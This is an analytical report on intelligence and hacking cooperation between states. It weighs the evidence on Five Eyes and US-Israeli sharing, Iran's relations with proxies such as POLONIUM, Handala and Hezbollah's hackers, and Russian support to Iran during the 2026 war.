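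The NSA was less willing to share technology. In a secret information paper from April, NSA (2013) wrote that Israel received "controlled access" to advanced American equipment through purchases, and that officials considered each new intelligence or technology project individually. ISNU complained that the NSA was slow to decide and reluctant to share technology unless it directly concerned a specific target. Stuxnet was aimed at such a target, which may be why the two countries could build it together while the NSA refused more general requests. In return, the NSA gained access to targets it found hard to reach and to Israeli codebreakers and analysts.

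### Did deep sharing depend on old institutions?

The closest cooperation in these cases took place between services that had worked together for a long time. The Five Eyes had shared intelligence for decades before they shared a hacking platform. The NSA and ISNU each had liaison officers at their own country's embassy, and a dedicated communications line linked the two services. The Institute for Palestine Studies dates an earlier agreement between them to 1993. Such arrangements help because programmers in five countries can exchange plugins only if they agree on an interface and keep to it, and a service that sends raw intercepts needs to know who will read them.

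Stuxnet fits this pattern less well. Sanger calls the collaboration "unusually tight" and attributes it to the needs of one operation and the fear of an Israeli air strike. An existing relationship probably made the collaboration easier to start, but a shared enemy and a deadline seem to have determined how far it went. The relationship also did not prevent the disputes over the worm's escape and the use of Flame.

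The cases are also a poor sample for deciding whether such institutions are necessary. The United States took part in all of them, and many of the documents come from the NSA's own files, where a standing programme produces far more documents than a favour between two officers. The cases support only the conclusion that a common platform or a steady flow of raw data probably requires a lasting arrangement, so a claim that Russia and Iran share at that level should include some evidence of one. A single exploit or password can pass between services with little prior contact.

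### Years passed before the public knew

The table gives the earliest firm date for each arrangement and the date when outsiders learned of it.

| What the partners shared | Earliest date | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Programme began in 2006 | Joint role in January 2011, details in June 2012 | Researchers found the worm, then officials talked |
| Five Eyes hacking platform | CSEC's slides, June 2010 | January 2015 | Snowden's files and Kaspersky's comparison |
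| Raw intercepts for Israel | Talks on safeguards, March 2009 | September 2013 | Snowden's files |
| Five Eyes workshops on phone spyware | November 2011 | May 2015 | Snowden's files |

The delays range from about three and a half to five years, or six for the details of Stuxnet. Regin may have been secret for much longer than the table suggests, since The Intercept found traces of its components from 2003. These figures are also biased downwards, because arrangements that are still secret have no end date and can't be counted.

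Security researchers found Stuxnet, Flame and Regin on victims' machines without relying on leaks, but they needed officials or documents to learn that more than one state had built or used the malware. The raw intercepts would have left no trace for a security company to find. Even the leak reported by the Guardian did not show how common it was to share such data. Common Dreams' *NSA Memo Shows US Gives Israel Access to 'Raw' Spy Data* (2013) says that after the Guardian's report, the Obama administration refused to discuss how many other countries received it.

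In early 2013, neither the Five Eyes platform nor the Israeli memorandum was in the public record. The lack of public reports of sharing between Russia and Iran, or between China and North Korea, is therefore weak evidence that they do not share.

The lack of public evidence is still some evidence against a common toolset in wide use. Western agencies and security companies search constantly for those countries' malware, and their governments often have reason to publicise what they find. If Russia and Iran had shared malware and used it in many countries for ten years, researchers would probably have found at least one puzzling case like Regin. The lack of public evidence is much weaker evidence against training, transfers of raw data or help with a single operation, because these leave few traces. Sharing among Western states does not make such sharing likely elsewhere, since the Five Eyes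 had a degree of trust that other partners may lack.

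## What does Iran give to the hacking groups that work with it?

Iran's hacking partners are mostly armed movements and hacker groups, not governments. Much of the evidence about them comes from security companies and from Israel, a frequent target with no reason to play down Iran's role. Some of the groups are Iranian services under another name, so the identity of the recipient matters in each case, as well as what it received.

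### POLONIUM may have received access

POLONIUM, a group Microsoft described in 2022, is the strongest candidate for an outside proxy. In about three months it attacked or broke into more than 20 organisations in Israel and one intergovernmental organisation that worked in Lebanon. It concentrated on manufacturers, IT companies and Israel's defence industry. Microsoft had high confidence that POLONIUM operated from Lebanon, and moderate confidence that it coordinated its work with groups affiliated with MOIS, Iran's intelligence ministry.

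Three pieces of evidence suggest that POLONIUM coordinated with Iran. It targeted several victims that had earlier been compromised by MERCURY, which US Cyber Command calls a subordinate element of MOIS. It controlled its malware through accounts on OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, as an Iranian group called Lyceum did. It also hid its addresses behind AirVPN, a commercial service that a third Iranian group often used. Anyone can open a OneDrive account or subscribe to AirVPN, so the shared victims are the strongest evidence.

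Microsoft thought these victims were unusual enough to suggest that POLONIUM and MOIS had similar assignments. It also said MOIS might have passed its access to POLONIUM. Microsoft called this a hypothesis and said it would keep watching both groups to test it.

Other Microsoft findings suggest that POLONIUM could break in without help. About 80 per cent of the victims whose machines were contacting the OneDrive accounts ran Fortinet equipment, and Microsoft suspected that the group had used a flaw in it that had been public since at least 2019. In another case, POLONIUM broke into an Israeli cloud provider and used that access to reach a law firm and an aviation company. A hand-off might therefore explain only some of the intrusions. Microsoft did not say how many victims POLONIUM and MERCURY had in common.

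There is no sign that Iran supplied POLONIUM's malware. Microsoft described the group's tools as unique, and at least one, CreepyDrive, was simple enough for a competent programmer to write without a state's help. It read its instructions from a text file in a OneDrive account, could copy files to and from the infected computer and run commands, and could not restart itself if it was stopped.

Microsoft did not link POLONIUM to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and party that Iran supports, and saw no connection between POLONIUM and Volatile Cedar, a Lebanese group also called Lebanese Cedar, which Israel identifies as Hezbollah's cyber unit. The evidence has not grown much since. MITRE's *POLONIUM* (2022), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups, still relied on Microsoft's assessment for the Iranian connection after an update in July 2026. Microsoft stated how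 confident it was that the group coordinated with Iran, but the hand-off is only inferred from overlap.

### Hand-offs inside Iran's intelligence ministry

Investigators have much better evidence that Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) groups give each other access to hacked networks. *Bad Karma, No Justice* (2024), by the research arm of the Israeli security company Check Point, describes two such groups. Scarred Manticore spies, and Void Manticore destroys data and publishes what it has stolen.

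Scarred Manticore had been in one victim's network for more than a year. While it was working on an infected machine, a new web shell (a script that lets an intruder run commands on a web server from outside) appeared there. Void Manticore then began to connect from a different set of internet addresses, using much cruder software. Early on, it logged in as a domain administrator, an account that controls a whole network of Windows computers. It also used a program, made for this target, that already contained an administrator's password. The intrusion ended with a wiper, malware that destroys data, named BiBi after the nickname of Israel's prime minister.

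This is stronger evidence than common victims alone, because finding Scarred Manticore's way in by chance would not explain Void Manticore's timing or the ready-made password. The same sequence had occurred in Albania in 2022. As in Israel, Scarred Manticore entered through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software and stole emails for over a year, and then Void Manticore came in to destroy data. Check Point concluded that the procedure had become routine.

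Shulman, Mimran and colleagues (2024) at Mandiant, Google's security company, studied UNC1860, a group that resembles Scarred Manticore. In *UNC1860 and the Temple of Oats*, they judged that the group probably opens networks for others. Their main evidence was two programs with graphical menus for controlling infected machines. One, TEMPLEPLAY, has tabs for running commands, moving files and using an infected machine as a relay to computers behind a firewall. An operator who knew nothing about the network could use TEMPLEPLAY to take over malware that UNC1860 had already installed.

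The program's ease of use does not prove that outsiders received it, because it would also suit UNC1860's own junior staff. Other evidence is mixed. In 2019 and 2020 Mandiant dealt with organisations that UNC1860 had entered before APT34, the Iranian group whose tools Turla took, and with others that APT34 had entered first. The two groups could have had the same targets, which would explain this as easily as one group handing access to the other. In March 2024 investigators of wiping attacks on Israeli organisations found a web shell and an installer that Mandiant attributes to UNC1860. But Mandiant could not independently confirm that UNC1860 had provided the access for the earlier attacks in Albania and Israel.

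When MOIS passes access to a network from its spies to its saboteurs, it is dividing up its own work, not equipping a proxy. The practice still makes the POLONIUM hypothesis more plausible, because MOIS had a working procedure that it could have extended to a group in Lebanon. It also suggests that such a group would get access rather than tools, since Void Manticore received a way in and a password but kept using its own cruder tools.

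### Handala is a front

Handala Hack, named after a Palestinian cartoon character, presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group. Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) identifies it as a persona of the hacking group Void Manticore. Void Manticore also operated as Homeland Justice, for attacks on Albania, and as Karma, which Handala seems to have replaced. Intrusions under all three names used very similar methods and wipers that shared code. In some cases the attackers used the name Karma inside the victim's network, and the stolen data then appeared on Handala's channels. They also sometimes failed to hide their location and connected to victims directly from Iranian internet addresses.

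The FBI has exposed Handala as a persona, according to JISS, an Israeli think tank. Some of its targets are of more interest to the Iranian government than to Palestinians. RRM Canada's *Iran-linked hacker group doxes journalists and amplifies leaked information through AI chatbots* reports that in July 2025 Handala published identity documents and intimate material belonging to five journalists at Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the regime.

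Handala has state backing but uses few advanced tools. In one intrusion, its operators used the victim's web browser to download two legitimate programs from their official sites, one to move around the network and the other to encrypt its disks. They ran a wiping script that an AI model had probably helped to write, and sometimes they deleted files by hand. Check Point says the group has bought access and malware from criminals. *Handala*, a report by the domain-tracking company DomainTools, found that the group's confirmed disruption of systems was relatively rare and that most of its operations exposed data.

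An attack by Handala is therefore evidence of what MOIS can do, but weak evidence of what Iran gives to other groups. Russian hacktivists in contact with Handala are also in contact with an Iranian service, whether or not they know it.

### Hezbollah and the attack on Ziv hospital

In late November 2023 hackers stole patient records from Ziv Medical Center, a hospital in Safed, northern Israel. CTech's *Iran and Hezbollah were behind cyberattack on Israeli hospital* (2023) put the number at 300,000. Three weeks later, after an investigation with the army and the Shin Bet security service, Israel's National Cyber Directorate attributed the attack to Agrius, a group affiliated with MOIS, "with the involvement of" Lebanese Cedar.

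Israel's clearest accusation that an Iranian service and Hezbollah's hackers carried out an operation together concerns the cyberattack on Ziv Hospital. But the directorate's quoted words do not specify what each side contributed, and other accounts differ. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel announces Iran, Hezbollah were behind Ziv Hospital cyber attack* reported that Agrius "used" Lebanese Cedar, which suggests that Iran was in charge. *Iran and Hezbollah Conduct Cyberattack on Israeli Hospital* (2023), from the Washington think tank FDD, said that Hezbollah operatives led the hackers. The directorate had named a man as the leader of Lebanese Cedar, and FDD may have taken this to mean that he led the attack. Iran could have supplied access, malware or only an instruction, and Hezbollah could have supplied the operators. Israel was also the victim and at war, so its account is a claim from one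 interested source.

Israeli officials have said such cooperation is common. Crisis Group (2024) noted that in April 2024 the directorate's head spoke of Iranian and Hezbollah groups "cooperating to attack Israel in every sector".

An earlier Israeli accusation concerned stolen data. In June 2022 the defence minister, Benny Gantz, said that Iranian security institutions, working with Hezbollah, had tried to steal material about the deployments of UNIFIL, the United Nations peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, according to The Times of Israel's *Gantz says Iran and Hezbollah tried to hack UN peace force* (2022). Hezbollah was supposed to use the material, which would have helped it locate the peacekeepers. Gantz did not elaborate, according to The New Arab's *Israel accuses Hezbollah of trying to hack UN Lebanon peacekeepers*, and UNIFIL said it had not heard of the attempt before. Even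 if Gantz was right about the attempt, Hezbollah may have received nothing.

BQT.Lock, a ransomware group, is different because it makes its own tools. *Hezbollah in the Digital Sphere*, by the Israeli research centre Alma Center and the cyber company Dos-Op, identifies the group's leader as a Lebanese engineering student and calls the group a direct arm of Hezbollah. The identification is fairly detailed and relies partly on a tattoo and a wristwatch that appear both in the student's private photographs and on the hacker's account. The link to Hezbollah as an organisation depends more on his slogans, choice of targets and activity in its scout movement, which could also fit a committed supporter working alone.

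The evidence for Iranian help is weaker still. BQT.Lock's leader boasts of joint attacks with pro-Iranian groups, but Alma concedes there is no evidence that Iran's government runs Cyber Fattah, one of those groups. Alma also calls LulzSec an Iranian group and credits it with attacks on Sony and the CIA, but British and American courts convicted hackers from their own countries of those attacks. Alma gives no evidence that Iran supplied BQT.Lock with a tool, and the group rents out its own ransomware to anyone who pays.

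Iran has funded and trained Hezbollah's fighters for decades, so it plausibly gives hackers money and training too. The specific claims about hackers, however, come from poor sources and include nothing that an outsider could check. An anonymous Lebanese expert, whom Worldcrunch quotes from the exile newspaper Kayhan-London, said that Iran paid for Lebanese Cedar and that its budget had risen by 600 per cent, with more than 300 hackers at one centre, but he gave no starting figure for the budget. Kurdsat's *Lebanese Hezbollah is developing its cyber capabilities with Iranian funding and training*, which relays a magazine report, adds that many of Hezbollah's cyber trainees are Iraqis who support Kataib Hezbollah, a pro-Iranian armed group in Iraq. If that is right, Hezbollah passes on some of the training.

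### Hamas and the Houthis

The public evidence that Iran equips Hamas's hackers is thin. WIRTE, a group affiliated with Hamas, spied across the Middle East for years and moved on to disruptive attacks during the war in Gaza. Check Point Research judged that WIRTE was the main user of IronWind, a program that installs further malware and contacts the attackers' servers. This suggests that WIRTE made IronWind itself rather than getting it from Iran, although a supplier could also have written it just for WIRTE.

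The best evidence that Iran gives data to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, involves a missile attack on a ship. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud company, a hacking group called Imperial Kitten searched for the location of a particular ship on 27 January 2024. Researchers link the group to the IRGC, Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 1 February the US military reported that the Houthis had fired a missile at that ship. The strike was ineffective. Amazon concluded that the case showed how hacking can provide precise intelligence for attacks at sea (The Hacker News, 2025).

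The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence if the search really was for a single ship. But Amazon saw only the search, not anyone passing the result to the Houthis, so the transfer is inferred from the timing. Ships also broadcast their positions, and commercial websites publish them, so the Houthis could have found the ship on their own or through other Iranian help. Iran already gave them missiles and drone parts, and a ship's position would have been a small addition to that support. The presumed recipients were also a missile crew, so the episode is not evidence about Houthi hackers.

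### The 2026 war

The war that Israel and the United States began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gave Iran strong reason to use whatever hacking capability its partners had, but the effects of hacking in Israel were modest at first. About a month later, the head of Israel's cyber directorate said that hackers linked to Iran had wiped the data of more than 50 small businesses and got into dozens of security cameras. They had not penetrated power grids, banks or hospitals, according to Insurance Journal's *Iran Wiped 50 Israeli Firms’ Data, Hacked Cameras, Official Says* (2026). SpaceWar reported that the security company CrowdStrike saw only "muted" retaliation from groups linked to the IRGC.

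This is some evidence against the idea that Iran had equipped a network of outside groups with powerful tools. The evidence is limited because air strikes had disrupted Iran's internet connections and chain of command, and because an Israeli official has reasons to play down the damage.

Many hacktivist groups claimed attacks, some in revenge for the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes them as a loose mix and "not a single organized force". They shared lists of targets, hired services that flood websites with traffic, and recycled data from old breaches. None of this requires help from Iran, since the services are sold openly and the data is already circulating.

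Of the wartime cases, MrHex has the most direct claim that one group gave information to another. DomainTools' *MrHex* traces it to JokerData, a site registered in December 2025 to sell stolen data. By August 2026 someone using the name MrDarkRoot was offering military data from more than 14 countries for $10,000 and sending buyers to a new MrHex site. On 30 September MrDarkRoot wrote on a forum that Handala had given the group information on Israeli and American targets to redistribute. In October DomainTools assessed that MrHex was an operation aligned with Iran that had obtained stolen information "in cooperation with Handala". It treated the relationship as a working judgement and "not as proof of common control".

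The cooperation is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. DomainTools could verify only some of the archives on the site, including emails of Gantz and of the FBI's director, Kash Patel. Handala and another Iranian front had already leaked those archives, so anyone could have copied them. The evidence of a hand-over would be much stronger if MrHex had published genuine files from a Handala operation before Handala did. MrDarkRoot was also trying to sell data, and a connection with a famous group would help attract buyers.

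His colleagues' other claims were unreliable. MrHex claimed to have caused an explosion at a gas facility in Granite City, Tennessee, but there is no such town. A screen recording from 18 September appears to show real access to the controls of a petroleum site, but no damage. DomainTools saw the move into industrial systems as a possible sign of closer direction by Handala. The recording does not connect Handala with the intrusion, and a data seller might have found or bought the access on his own.

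### How many cases involve an advanced tool?

An advanced tool here means software that the recipient would have struggled to write or buy. The table lists what each recipient may have obtained from an Iranian service.

| Recipient | Relation to Iran's government | What may have passed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void Manticore | MOIS group | Access and administrator passwords | Traces in victims' networks in two countries |
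| Users of UNC1860's controllers | Probably other MOIS groups | Access, with software to manage it | Inference from the software's design |
| POLONIUM | Group in Lebanon | Access | Hypothesis based on common victims |
| Lebanese Cedar | Hezbollah's unit, according to Israel | Unspecified help at Ziv; money and training | Israeli statement; anonymous and second-hand claims |
| BQT.Lock | Hezbollah's arm, according to Alma | Nothing specific | Its leader's boasts of joint attacks |
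| WIRTE | Affiliated with Hamas | Nothing specific | None that points to Iran |
| Houthi forces | Armed movement that Iran supplies | A ship's location | Timing |
| MrHex | Unclear | Stolen data | A seller's claim |

The evidence does not show that any of the six groups outside Iran's services received an advanced tool. Two of them, POLONIUM and MrHex, may have received access or data, and the Houthis may have received a location. The only probable transfer of specialised software was by UNC1860, and that software seems to have stayed within the ministry.

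Many security companies watch Israeli networks for malware, so the lack of a known shared tool is more informative than the lack of proof of training. But analysts often identify Iranian groups by their malware. If Iran gave Hezbollah a private MOIS backdoor, an analyst who found it in an Israeli network might well attribute Hezbollah's intrusion to MOIS. Some transfers of tools could therefore be recorded as ordinary Iranian operations.

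### Are the proxies only labels?

Some researchers think most of Iran's supposed proxies are names for its own units. Handala, Karma and Homeland Justice fit this view well. DomainTools' *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* argues that using several personas makes a centrally controlled campaign look decentralised. The IRGC also seems to use personas this way. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* uses leaked files to tie Moses Staff, a supposed hacktivist group, to the state group APT35, and DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* describes CyberAv3ngers as a propaganda front for an IRGC unit.

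Other researchers put groups that are independent of the state in a separate category. Graphika's *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, on an earlier war between Israel and Iran, distinguished the "organic" activity of ideological groups from that of state-backed personas. CSIS's *Beyond Hacktivism* also separates hacktivists from groups that belong to the IRGC and MOIS.

The names behind the most damaging attacks are probably labels used by the Iranian state, while the many small groups that flood websites with traffic and repost old data are probably independent. They are independent largely because they need so little, and there is little sign that Iran gives them anything.

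It is harder to tell whether the Lebanese groups are outside partners or part of MOIS. Microsoft is confident that POLONIUM worked from Lebanon, but its members could have been MOIS staff posted to Beirut. POLONIUM has its own tools, which suggests a separate team, but Void Manticore also has its own tools and belongs to the ministry. The evidence that Lebanese Cedar is an outside partner is stronger, because Israel named its leader and placed the group under Hezbollah. If POLONIUM is a MOIS team abroad, the only suspected hand-off of network access to an outside group was also internal.

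## Has Russia given Iran hacking tools?

Nobody has publicly shown that Russia gave Iran a tool for breaking into computers. The most specific claim dates from 2023, when anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that Russia had "likely" provided software for hacking dissidents' phones. There is much better evidence that Russia gave Iran satellite images of American bases during the 2026 war. The two governments have also signed agreements that would let their services share a great deal, so it matters how far they have acted on them.

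### The agreements of 2021 and 2025

The Russian and Iranian foreign ministers signed an information security agreement in Moscow on 26 January 2021, according to Iran's Foreign Ministry's *Iran, Russia Sign Information Security Cooperation Pact* (2021). It covers cybersecurity, technology transfer, joint training and coordination at the United Nations. Technology transfer and training could include hacking. But Wechsler, in *The Iran-Russia Cyber Agreement and U.S. Strategy in the Middle East*, judged the agreement largely defensive. He expected the two sides to exchange intelligence and improve their defences, but thought years of mutual suspicion made them unlikely to share offensive tools.

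Defensive cooperation can still help hackers. Wechsler suggested that Russian teams might monitor Iranian networks, find American or Israeli malware there and rework it for their own use. Iran would then be supplying Russia with malware. Wechsler did not claim that this had happened.

Presidents Vladimir Putin and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a much broader treaty on 17 January 2025, which took effect in early October that year, according to Iran Daily's *Partnership Treaty Tehran-Moscow response to snapback* (2025). Article 4 of the text, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Treaty on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2025), provides that the two countries' intelligence and security agencies "shall exchange information and experience" under separate agreements. Article 11 continues the 2021 agreement and adds cooperation on managing "national segments of the Internet", which mostly concerns each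 state's control of the internet at home.

The treaty doesn't mention malware, exploits or hacking operations. Two services that shared such things would hardly say so in a public treaty, so the omission means little. Article 4 does provide the kind of lasting arrangement that deep sharing among Western states seemed to need. But it only commits the Russian and Iranian services to cooperate, and the analyst Annie Fixler said in FDD's *Iran Obtains Advanced Cyber Warfare Capabilities from Russia* (2023) that previous cyber agreements had "yielded limited fruit".

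### Russian software for watching Iranians

The best-documented Russian technology linked to Iran is for surveillance and censorship. Citizen Lab's *You Move, They Follow* (2023) analyses leaked emails from Ariantel, an Iranian company that sells mobile service over other operators' networks. Ariantel had selected Protei, a telecommunications supplier founded in Russia, to provide central parts of its network, including deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it passes and can block or slow some of it. Protei sent Ariantel a document recording a successful test in which its equipment restricted bandwidth, blocked certain services and logged users' activity.

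Iran's telecommunications regulator requires every operator to connect to the regulator's monitoring system. Officials could use that connection to request a list of all the phones near a particular mast, or to force a phone onto a slower network. Protei's equipment would have supplied some of the information and carried out some of the commands.

Citizen Lab found advanced negotiations but no fully signed agreements, and could not tell how much of the system Iran had built. Later accounts are less careful. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Protei had "begun providing" censorship software, and Global Voices' *Iran’s digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026) says Citizen Lab discovered that Protei was helping to build the system. The test document makes it fairly likely that Protei delivered something, but a supplier can also run a test before a sale that falls through.

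Protei's role is also weak evidence of a decision by the Russian government. A Canadian company, PortaOne, and a British consultancy, Telinsol, took part in the same talks, and their involvement does not show that Canada or Britain was arming Iran. But Protei has contracts with Russia's defence ministry and would probably not have gone ahead against the government's wishes, which suggests that the government at least permitted its involvement.

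Equipment of this kind isn't a hacking tool, because the network's owner has to install it. It helps Iran watch its own population but cannot get an Iranian operator into an Israeli hospital's network.

### The Wall Street Journal's "cyber weapons"

In March 2023 The Wall Street Journal published an article headlined "Russia Supplies Iran With Cyber Weapons as Military Cooperation Grows". DefenceHub's *Tehran is receiving advanced surveillance software after providing drones for Ukraine battlefield* reproduces the text, which makes a weaker claim than the headline. People familiar with the matter said that Russia had provided eavesdropping devices, advanced cameras, lie detectors and equipment for monitoring communications. None of these is a cyber weapon. They also said Russia had "likely already shared" more advanced software for hacking the phones and systems of dissidents and adversaries.

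The article connects Iran's sale of drones to Russia for use in Ukraine with Iran's wish for cyber help, fighter jets and attack helicopters. It doesn't report that Russia promised a particular tool in return for a particular delivery, though it is sometimes read as describing a trade of cyber weapons for drones.

IranWire kept the word "likely" when it summarised the article, but FDD dropped it. The day after the Journal's report, FDD told readers that Russia had been providing software that let Iran hack into dissidents' phones.

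The Journal's sources also said that Moscow had long refused to share offensive tools with Iran for fear they would end up for sale on the dark web, but had now decided that the military relationship was worth the risk. This is the strongest reason to take the claim seriously, because it explains both why Russia had withheld such tools and why it might now share them. Still, the article doesn't identify the sources' governments or name any software.

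If Russia had given Iran advanced tools for use abroad, Israel would be a likely place to see them. JNS's *J'lem fears Moscow may transfer advanced cyber capabilities to Iran* was written during the war in Gaza, more than a year after the Journal's article. It quotes a senior official who thought Iran was probably gaining access to sophisticated Russian capabilities. Yet Israel's national cyber defenders had not detected any change in the technical level of the attacks. Most attackers were exploiting known flaws that organisations had failed to fix. The attacks of the 2026 war were not obviously more advanced.

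This counts against a large transfer of tools for attacking Israel. It barely tests the Journal's claim about dissidents, because Israeli defenders don't see what Iranian police install on a protester's phone in Tehran. Researchers would have to examine dissidents' phones to find such software, and would still need to show that it came from Russia.

### Images of American bases

The 2026 war gave Russia a new reason to help Iran. *Russia is aiding Iran’s war effort by providing intel* (Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues, 2026) reported on 6 March that Russia was giving Iran the locations and movements of American troops, ships and aircraft. It cited several people familiar with US intelligence, one of whom said that much of the material was satellite imagery. On 11 March, *Russia is giving Iran specific advice on drone tactics* (Paton Walsh, 2026) quoted a Western intelligence official who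 said that Russia was also advising Iran on drone targeting, using methods from the war in Ukraine. *US Officials Warn Russia-Iran Cooperation Expanding in Middle East* (Newsmax, 2026), relaying The Wall Street Journal, added that Iran used the images to plan strikes and assess the damage.

*Russia supplies Iran with cyber support, spy imagery to hone attacks* (Balmforth and Irish, Reuters, 7 April 2026) describes a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that gives the most detailed account. It lists at least 24 Russian satellite surveys between 21 and 31 March, covering 46 military bases, airports, oil fields and other sites in 11 countries. Five of the surveys were of King Khalid Military City in Saudi Arabia, apparently to find an American air defence system. According to the assessment, Russia and Iran exchanged the images through a permanent communications channel, and Russian military intelligence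 officers in Tehran might also have helped.

Reuters could not independently confirm the assessment, but a Western military source and a regional security source partly supported it. Both said their own intelligence showed intense Russian satellite activity and that Russia had shared images with Iran. The regional source also confirmed that a Russian satellite had photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia a few days before Iran struck it on 27 March and hit an American radar aircraft. According to the assessment, a satellite passed over the base again the next day.

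Ukraine is not the only source for the claim that Russia shared imagery. American sources had made it a month earlier, and by November European intelligence services were saying the same, according to HotNews.ro's *O afacere militară discretă dintre Moscova și Teheran*. All of these sources are anonymous, and none has published an image that Iran received. But they come from several governments, and the American government was not eager to accuse Russia. President Donald Trump said only that Moscow might be helping "a bit", and his envoy Steve Witkoff said the United States accepted Russia's denial.

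The effect of the images is harder to establish. Ukraine saw a "clear pattern" in which Iran attacked bases within days of Russia surveying them. But Iran was firing at American bases throughout the month, and Russia had its own reasons to photograph them, so some attacks would have followed a survey by chance. Bertrand and colleagues said it was unclear whether Russian intelligence had contributed to any particular attack.

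### The assessment's claims about hacking

The same assessment said that Russian and Iranian hackers were working together. Its evidence for this is much weaker than its evidence on imagery.

The assessment described contact on Telegram between Handala Hack, the front for Iran's intelligence ministry, and the Russian groups Z-Pentest Alliance, NoName057(16) and DDoSia Project. In March, Handala and others posted a warning about attacks on Israeli energy companies, while the Russian groups published login credentials for control systems at critical infrastructure sites in Israel. If the credentials worked, this was a real transfer of access, and the only one in the assessment. But anyone on the channel could read them, including the Israelis, who could then change the passwords, so a service that wanted to help Iranian hackers break in would do better to send the credentials privately.

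Ukraine's second, more serious claim is that Iranian groups used techniques they seemed to have obtained from hackers in Russian military intelligence. The example Balmforth and Irish report is that Homeland Justice and Karmabelow80, two more names that Iran's intelligence ministry uses, registered domains through ProfitServer, a hosting company in Chelyabinsk. This doesn't support the claim, because renting from a Russian company is not a hacking technique. Ukraine may have better examples that it kept secret to protect its sources, but without them outsiders have no good reason to believe the claim.

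An earlier Ukrainian statement has a similar weakness. On 19 March the government's Centre for Countering Disinformation said that Russia was passing its experience of destructive operations to Iran, according to LB.ua's *ЦПД* (2026). As an example, the centre said that Z-Pentest, a group it linked to Russian military intelligence, had claimed responsibility for disrupting American networks, including video surveillance systems. Such an attack would help Iran in a loose sense, but it would not pass any experience to Iranians.

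Russia rejected the assessment the day after Reuters reported it. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called the claim of joint hacking "yet another lie" (Antonov 2026, *Russia denies Ukrainian intelligence assessment*). Her denial is weak evidence either way, because Russia has also denied sharing intelligence on American forces, and several governments' sources contradict that denial.

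### Does distrust limit what Russia shares?

Nikita Shah and Justin Sherman, writing for CSIS, accept that some cooperation in hacking is taking place but argue that the evidence for it is thin and that news reports have overstated it. They say contact between hacktivists doesn't amount to cooperation between states, even if one of the groups has links to a government agency. Joint work by Russian and Iranian military hacking units would almost certainly need approval from senior officials, and they found nothing in public sources to corroborate it.

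They also give reasons to think that Russia would hold back. The Russian group Turla took over an Iranian group's tools and servers, so Iran knows that Russian spies have treated it as a target. Either country could study a tool it received and use it against the country that supplied it. Each also has to worry that the other is spying on its networks.

Shah and Sherman are right that the public evidence is weak, but they trace the hacking claims only to the Ukrainian assessment. The regional security source also told Reuters that Russia appeared to be helping Iran in cyberspace. The general claim therefore has a second source, but the details still come from Ukraine, and the regional source may have got some of its information from Kyiv.

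Their argument about distrust is weaker, because Russia has shared other sensitive technology with Iran. In late 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Russian engineers were helping Iran build an engine for intercontinental missiles, according to Infokava's *Russia helping Iran build engine for intercontinental missiles, WSJ reports*. The newspaper said specialists from the company that designed the original Soviet engine had provided technical support, and Russian firms had supplied materials and components. If the report is right, distrust did not stop Russia from helping Iran develop one of the most dangerous weapons it could acquire.

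According to the same report, however, Iran had obtained information about this engine from North Korea in 2011 and had spent years trying to reproduce it. US officials saw no evidence that Russia was helping with guidance or with protecting a warhead from the heat of re-entry, and some thought the Kremlin was in no hurry to help with either. Russia seems to have helped with a part that Iran was already working on, while withholding others that it still lacked.

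If Russia treats hacking the same way, it might give Iran older exploits, ordinary malware or advice while keeping its best tools. Shah and Sherman's argument is about the most sophisticated capabilities, so it doesn't rule this out. The Israeli evidence doesn't rule it out either, because ordinary tools would not raise the technical level of Iran's attacks enough for defenders to notice.

Another objection is that Russia's need for Iranian weapons in Ukraine outweighed its wish to withhold hacking tools, as The Dispatch's *The Growing Threat of Cyber Cooperation Between Russia and Iran* argues. That was plausible in 2022 and 2023, when Russia depended on Iranian drones. Russia has since learned to mass-produce them at home, which has reduced Iran's leverage. Russia's help in 2026 is easier to explain by its interest in increasing the war's toll on the United States.

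### Talks and training in Moscow

Russia and Iran continued to hold official talks on cybersecurity in 2026. In August they met in Moscow to discuss cybercrime and the protection of critical infrastructure and communications networks, according to Press TV's *Iran, Russia discuss cybersecurity cooperation, protection of critical infrastructure* (2026). Interfax's *РФ и Иран обсудили вопросы кибербезопасности и сотрудничество в области ИИ* reported another round on 1 October, citing Iran's state news agency. The delegations discussed putting the 2021 agreement into practice, including joint projects, AI infrastructure and training staff to respond to attacks. Foreign ministry officials led both delegations, and they would be unlikely to handle a transfer of malware between intelligence services.

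Russia also trains some young Iranians. Seven attended Positive Hack Camp in Moscow from 25 July to 9 August, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian youth attending intl. cybersecurity camp in Russia*. The Russian security company Positive Technologies ran the camp with support from the Ministry of Digital Development. It taught penetration testing, which involves breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses and requires largely the same skills as hacking. CSIS mentions other contacts, including the attendance of Iranian companies linked to the intelligence ministry at Russian hacking competitions.

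Training can be more useful than a tool, but this camp was small and hardly secret, with 100 participants from 20 countries. It lasted only two weeks, far too short to train an operator. The competitions are more relevant because an intelligence contractor could meet Russian counterparts there, but attendance alone does not show that anyone passed on a tool.

### Why imagery would be easier to give

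Russia can share a photograph of an air base at little risk. The image reveals something about the quality of Russian satellites, but Iran can't use it against Russia, and it loses its value within days, when the aircraft move. A hacking tool can stay useful until someone discovers it, and anyone who obtains a copy can study how it works. Russia has particular reason to worry about sharing tools with Iran, because Turla's own break-in showed that another country could find a Russian tool on an Iranian hacker's machine.

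Iran could also use the images immediately, because it already had missiles and drones and needed to know where to aim them. A hacking tool would have been less urgent, because Iranian hackers have their own software and can buy more from criminals, and a tool is of little use without a way into the target.

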